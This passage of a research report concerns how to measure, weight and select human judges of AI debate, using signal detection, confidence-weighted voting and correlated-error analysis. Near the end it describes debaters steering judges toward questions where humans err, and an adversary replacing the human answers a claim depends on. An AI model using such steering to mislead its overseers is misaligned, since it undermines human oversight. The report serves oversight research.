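The mixed model for lie detection would need extra terms for the debate and the debater. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) explains how to fit such models. Fleming's hierarchical method could estimate the group's M-ratio. To test whether subclaims matter to verdicts, the researchers could check whether judges who misjudge a debate's most important subclaim are more likely to choose the wrong winner. With 40 judges and 80 debates, they would have 3,200 verdicts for this test.

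**Sample size.** The estimates below assume a judge as accurate as Judge A, a correlation of 0.3 between subclaims in the same debate, three minutes to read a debate and 20 seconds to rate each subclaim. Under these assumptions, rating four or five subclaims per debate gives the most information per hour.

| Aim for one judge | Subclaims | Debates | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| d' with a standard error of 0.2 | 330 | 83 | 6 hours |
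| d' with a standard error of 0.1 | 1,320 | 330 | 24 hours |
| M-ratio with the equivalent of 400 independent trials | 760 | 190 | 14 hours |

The first aim is realistic. Recchia and colleagues' participants each spent about 16 hours on research. A pilot study should measure the correlation first, because a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the number of debates needed from 83 to 57.

The last row uses 400 trials because Guggenmos recommends at least that many for M-ratio, and Rahnev considers it ideal for comparing people. Even with 400 trials, A's meta-d' would have a standard error of about 0.22, and an M-ratio of 0.69 would have a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 1.1. Individual M-ratios are therefore too imprecise to justify 14 hours of each judge's time. But testing 40 judges on 80 debates each could estimate the group's average d' to within about 0.2 and its average M-ratio to within about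 0.15, if subclaims vary in believability about as much as the lie-detection clips did.

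## 2025 and 2026: Using judges' scores to weight and select them

A developer with scores for a group of judges could give more weight to the better ones when training an AI system. AISI's research agenda includes the question of whether judges' confidence could be used for the same purpose. The developer would give less weight to choices a judge was unsure of, and to judges whose confidence is poorly calibrated. The question is still open, and The Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million, invites researchers to work on it, among other questions.

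### The best weights for independent votes

Suppose true and false statements are equally common and judges make their errors independently. If a judge who is right with probability p answers "true", the odds that the statement is true go from 1 to p/(1 − p). A second judge's "true" multiplies those odds by that judge's own ratio, and a "false" divides them by it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote gets the weight

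w = ln(p/(1 − p))

and the group should choose the answer with the larger total. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under these conditions, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, explain.

Judges who are right 70%, 70% and 85% of the time get weights of 0.85, 0.85 and 1.73. The third judge narrowly outvotes the other two, whose combined weight is 1.69, so the group is right 85% of the time. A simple majority would be right 84.7% of the time, so the weights add almost nothing. They help more when one judge is far better than the rest. If the third judge were right 95% of the time, the weighted vote would be right 95% of the time, compared with 89% for a simple majority.

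The same rule can weight a single judge's verdicts by confidence. Judge A's high-confidence verdicts are right 77% of the time and get a weight of 1.20, while the low-confidence ones are right 62.5% of the time and get 0.51. One high-confidence verdict therefore outweighs two low-confidence ones but not three. Three judges like A would be right 78.4% of the time by simple majority and 79.0% with these weights. Adding two more such judges would help much more, raising the simple majority's accuracy to 83.7%.

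Better confidence ratings would improve the group's accuracy, but only to a limit. In the signal detection model, an impression x changes the log odds by d'x. If three judges with A's d' of 1.05 could each report d'x exactly, the group's d' would be √3 × 1.05, or 1.82, and the group would be right 82% of the time.

### Which measure each use needs

A developer needs d' to choose judges. The test can be less precise than one used to assess a single person, because errors in individual scores partly cancel out across the people chosen. If a pool of judges has an average d' of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.34 in real ability (the spread in the lie-detection example), keeping the top quarter after a test with a standard error of 0.2 would raise the average d' to about 1.42. For unbiased judges, that is an increase from 70% to 76% correct. Selecting with a test of only 40 independent statements,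 which has a standard error of about 0.41, would still raise accuracy to about 75%.

Weights for individual judges are more sensitive to luck. About one in nine judges with a true accuracy of 70% would get at least 17 of 20 test questions right, and so be weighted as if their accuracy were at least 85%. A judge with a perfect record would get an infinite weight. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a safer weight, the observed proportion correct minus one half, but a group using it can't take full advantage of one outstanding judge.

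Correcting a judge's leaning also requires the criterion. Judge B is right 70% of the time, like A, but B's two verdicts need different weights. "True" gets a weight of ln(0.96/0.56), or 0.54, and "false" gets ln(0.44/0.04), or 2.40. If A and B judged the same statements and their verdicts had equal weight, every disagreement would be a tie, and settling ties with a coin toss would make the pair right 70% of the time. With the separate weights, the pair answers "true" only when both judges do, and is right 75% of the time.

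When true and false statements are not equally common, the developer should also add the log of the initial odds to the total. Berend and Kontorovich say these odds are easy to estimate from data. Estimating them is much harder for questions whose answers nobody knows.

Calibration matters if the developer takes stated confidence at face value. A's "high" means 90% and would get a weight of 2.20, while "low" means 60% and would get 0.41. It would then take six "low" votes to outweigh one "high" vote, when three should be enough. Someone who always says 99% but is right 70% of the time would get a weight of 4.60, enough to outvote five honest judges who say 70%. A developer with a long record of judges' answers can correct this by relabelling the ratings.

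A judge who guesses and always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but should get a weight of zero. AISI's suggestion of giving less weight to badly calibrated people would therefore miss well-calibrated judges who can't tell truth from deception. It would also penalize miscalibration, which a developer can often correct.

Confidence weighting helps only if a judge has metacognitive sensitivity. If a judge's confident and hesitant verdicts are right equally often, they should get equal weight, as in ordinary voting, and weighting them unequally would only add noise.

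### Pairs who share their confidence

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, tested whether people can combine their confidence by talking. Two partners each decided which of two brief displays contained a faint target, then discussed the trials where they disagreed. In the first experiment, the joint decisions of the 15 pairs were better on average than the better partner's own decisions.

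The results fitted a model in which each partner reports how far an impression is from the criterion, in units of that person's own noise. The pair adds the two reports. Their averages add up, but so do their variances, so

pair's d' = (d'₁ + d'₂)/√2

For A and B, the pair's d' is 1.87, compared with 1.60 for B alone. But a pair does worse than its better member if the weaker one's d' is less than about 41% (√2 − 1) of the better one's. If A shared confidence this way with an average lie detector, whose d' is 0.23, the pair's d' would be 0.91, and accuracy would fall from A's 70% to 67%. In the second experiment, Bahrami and colleagues secretly added noise to one partner's display, and most pairs below the 41% limit did worse than their better member.

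The loss occurs because a weak judge's impression counts as much as a strong judge's impression of the same size. Multiplying each report by that judge's d' would correct this and give the pair a d' of √(d'₁² + d'₂²), which is never lower than the better member's. A and the average lie detector would then have a joint d' of 1.07. The best results therefore require both kinds of weighting in AISI's question: weighting judges by d' and adjusting those weights for each verdict according to confidence.

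People seem to make part of this correction themselves. *Does interaction matter?* compared discussion with taking the more confident partner's answer. Taking the more confident answer worked as well as discussion when partners were nearly equally reliable, but worse when they were not, because people who talked considered how credible each other's confidence was.

In two further experiments by Bahrami and colleagues, pairs who could share only their choices did no better than their better member, even when they learned the right answer after each trial. Pairs who could talk did better than either member alone, even though they never learned the right answers. Supervisors of advanced AI systems may also have to judge without learning the right answers, but it is unknown whether the result extends from detecting faint targets to judging arguments.

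### When a less accurate adviser helps more

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, analysed a person who sees an AI adviser's answer and confidence, then either accepts the answer or keeps their own. Let h be the person's accuracy, a the adviser's accuracy, and s the distance between the adviser's confidence on right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. The person should follow the advice whenever the adviser's confidence implies a better chance than h. The resulting accuracy is

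h[aΦ(r) + (1 − a)Φ(r + s)] + a[1 − Φ(r)]

where r = [ln(h/(1 − h)) − ln(a/(1 − a))]/s − s/2

The first term covers questions on which the person keeps their own answer, and the second covers correct advice that the person follows. The table applies the formula to two invented advisers. "Area" is the area under the adviser's type 2 ROC curve.

| | Adviser right 75%, area 0.60 | Adviser right 65%, area 0.90 |
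|---|---|---|
| Person right 70% alone | 76% | 82% |
| Person right 50% alone | 75% | 74% |

The less accurate adviser is more useful to the more capable person, who can answer the questions on which the adviser is unsure. The weaker person can answer few of those questions, so the adviser's accuracy matters more. Li and Steyvers likewise find that the less accurate adviser is not more useful when the person performs at chance. This limits the help that good AI confidence ratings could give judges who know far less than the system they supervise.

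The formula assumes that the person knows how often the adviser is right at each confidence level, and that the person is equally accurate whether or not the adviser is sure. Questions that are hard for an AI system may also be hard for its judge, which would reduce the benefit. The formula also assumes that confidence in right and wrong answers follows two normal distributions of equal width, the same assumption that makes type 2 d' unreliable. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

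Li and Steyvers also tested the idea on 110 people, who each watched 100 three-second animations and decided which of four colours had the most dots. They saw an AI's answer and confidence before giving a final answer, and learned the correct answer after every trial.

| AI's accuracy | Area for the AI's confidence | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
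| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The 55% adviser helped people significantly more than the first three 66% advisers did. But an area of 0.99 means the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, and people got constant feedback, so they could learn how far to trust that confidence. Neither condition is likely in a debate about an unsolved question.

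The formula also applies if the "adviser" is a human judge and the developer can send doubtful cases to someone else. The value of the judge's confidence then depends on how good that second opinion is.

### Weighting training examples

If an example has only one rating, there are no other ratings to weigh it against, so the weight instead determines how strongly the example changes the model. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small language model labelled which of two answers was better, and a larger model trained on those labels. With Qwen models, training on only the 30% of labels with the highest confidence gave a score of 71.3 on the paper's measure of accuracy, compared with 63.2 for all the small model's labels and 61.8 for human labels.

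The labeller's confidence was clearly useful, but the labeller was a machine, and people's confidence ratings may be less informative. Discarding the least confident 70% also removes many of the hardest examples, where supervision most needs to improve. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes giving less weight to inconsistent raters and to items whose ratings change with the wording. It warns that excluding such ratings altogether may discard valid information along with the noise.

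### Errors that judges share

All the vote weights above assume that judges make independent errors. In *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021) ensured this by showing each member of a group a different sequence of red and blue discs from the same simulated coin. Seven groups of three discussed whether the coin was fair. Weighting the members' separate votes by confidence matched the accuracy of the discussions, while simple majority voting did worse. Meyen and colleagues warn that radiologists who read the same X-ray are not independent, because its quality affects them all. Judges of a debate may also make correlated errors, since they all read the same transcript.

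For 100 independent judges who are each right 70% of the time, Berend and Kontorovich's bound guarantees a group error rate below 1 in 4,000. Suppose instead that the judges are each right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but the group will be right on only about 80% of questions, however many judges join. On the other fifth, about 70 judges in 100 choose the wrong answer, and adding up the judges' weights as if they were independent would put the odds in favour of that answer at about 500 trillion to one.

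Confidence can make this worse. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired people who never met and took the more confident one's answer to each question. On a visual task like the one Bahrami and colleagues used, this was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member. Koriat then used comparisons of lines and shapes that included some deceptive items:

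| | Better member | More confident answer |
|---|---|---|
| Items most people got right | 82.5% | 85.9% |
| Items most people got wrong | 26.6% | 19.9% |

Koriat's explanation is that people draw on much the same impressions and feel confident when most of those they recall support the same answer. Confidence therefore depends on how popular an answer is, whether or not it is right. For example, someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia is likely to be more confident than someone who correctly says Canberra.

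Weighting one person's own answers by confidence had smaller effects. When people repeated the task a week later, taking each person's more confident answer raised accuracy from 81.2% to 82.5% on the items most people got right. On the deceptive items, accuracy fell from 25.0% to 24.1%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Weighting by agreement has a similar weakness. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is, then gives more weight in training to comparisons on which annotators agree. In the example of 100 judges, about 80% would agree on the questions the group got right and 70% on those it got wrong, so agreement would be a poor guide to which answers were right. It might also be a poor guide with Recchia and colleagues' freelancers, who became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the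 answers were wrong.

One partial remedy is to ask judges how many others will agree with them. *Making better decisions in groups* reports that favouring answers that get more votes than people predicted can beat both majority voting and confidence weighting. For example, people who know that Australia's capital is Canberra may expect most others to say Sydney, so Canberra gets more votes than predicted. The method needs a minority who know the answer, and on questions beyond human expertise there may be no such people.

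### Questions beyond the judges' knowledge

Judges' scores come from questions with known answers and may not carry over to other questions. *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance* examined a version of this problem by selecting people on one set of questions and testing them on another. In its simulations, the most confident group did much worse on the test when selection relied on a single training question. In most of its tasks, confidence and accuracy go together, so the results may not extend to deceptive questions.

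In 2025 Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI proposed designing debate to tolerate human errors that nobody can locate. He assumed that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, may replace the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to that fraction. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if some argument for her claim survives whatever Bob replaces. An argument that depends on a single human judgment would usually fail, so Alice needs several independent ways to support her claim.

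Irving pointed out that ε depends on which questions are included. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer them towards strange questions that fall almost entirely within that 1%. A judge's d' on ordinary questions would then not predict these errors.

A commenter asked how to check ε by experiment without knowing the right answers. The reply was that teams with more expertise and time can sometimes produce more accurate answers for comparison, provided researchers know which distribution of questions to sample. The reply also suggested that developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little, but conceded that this option "isn't amazing". It would show how much human error the procedure can allow for while still making useful progress, which may be less than the judges make.

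Another objection in the comments was that the human answers relevant to any one claim may cover only a tiny share of all possible questions. If Bob can choose which answers to replace after seeing the claim, he could replace all the relevant ones, and Alice would lose even when she was right.

Expert teams could help test whether judges' scores carry over to harder questions. Researchers could choose and weight judges using easy questions, then have them judge debates on questions that only a specialist team could settle. If the same judges still scored highest and their weights still improved the group's verdicts, that would be some evidence for using the scores a little beyond the questions that produced them.
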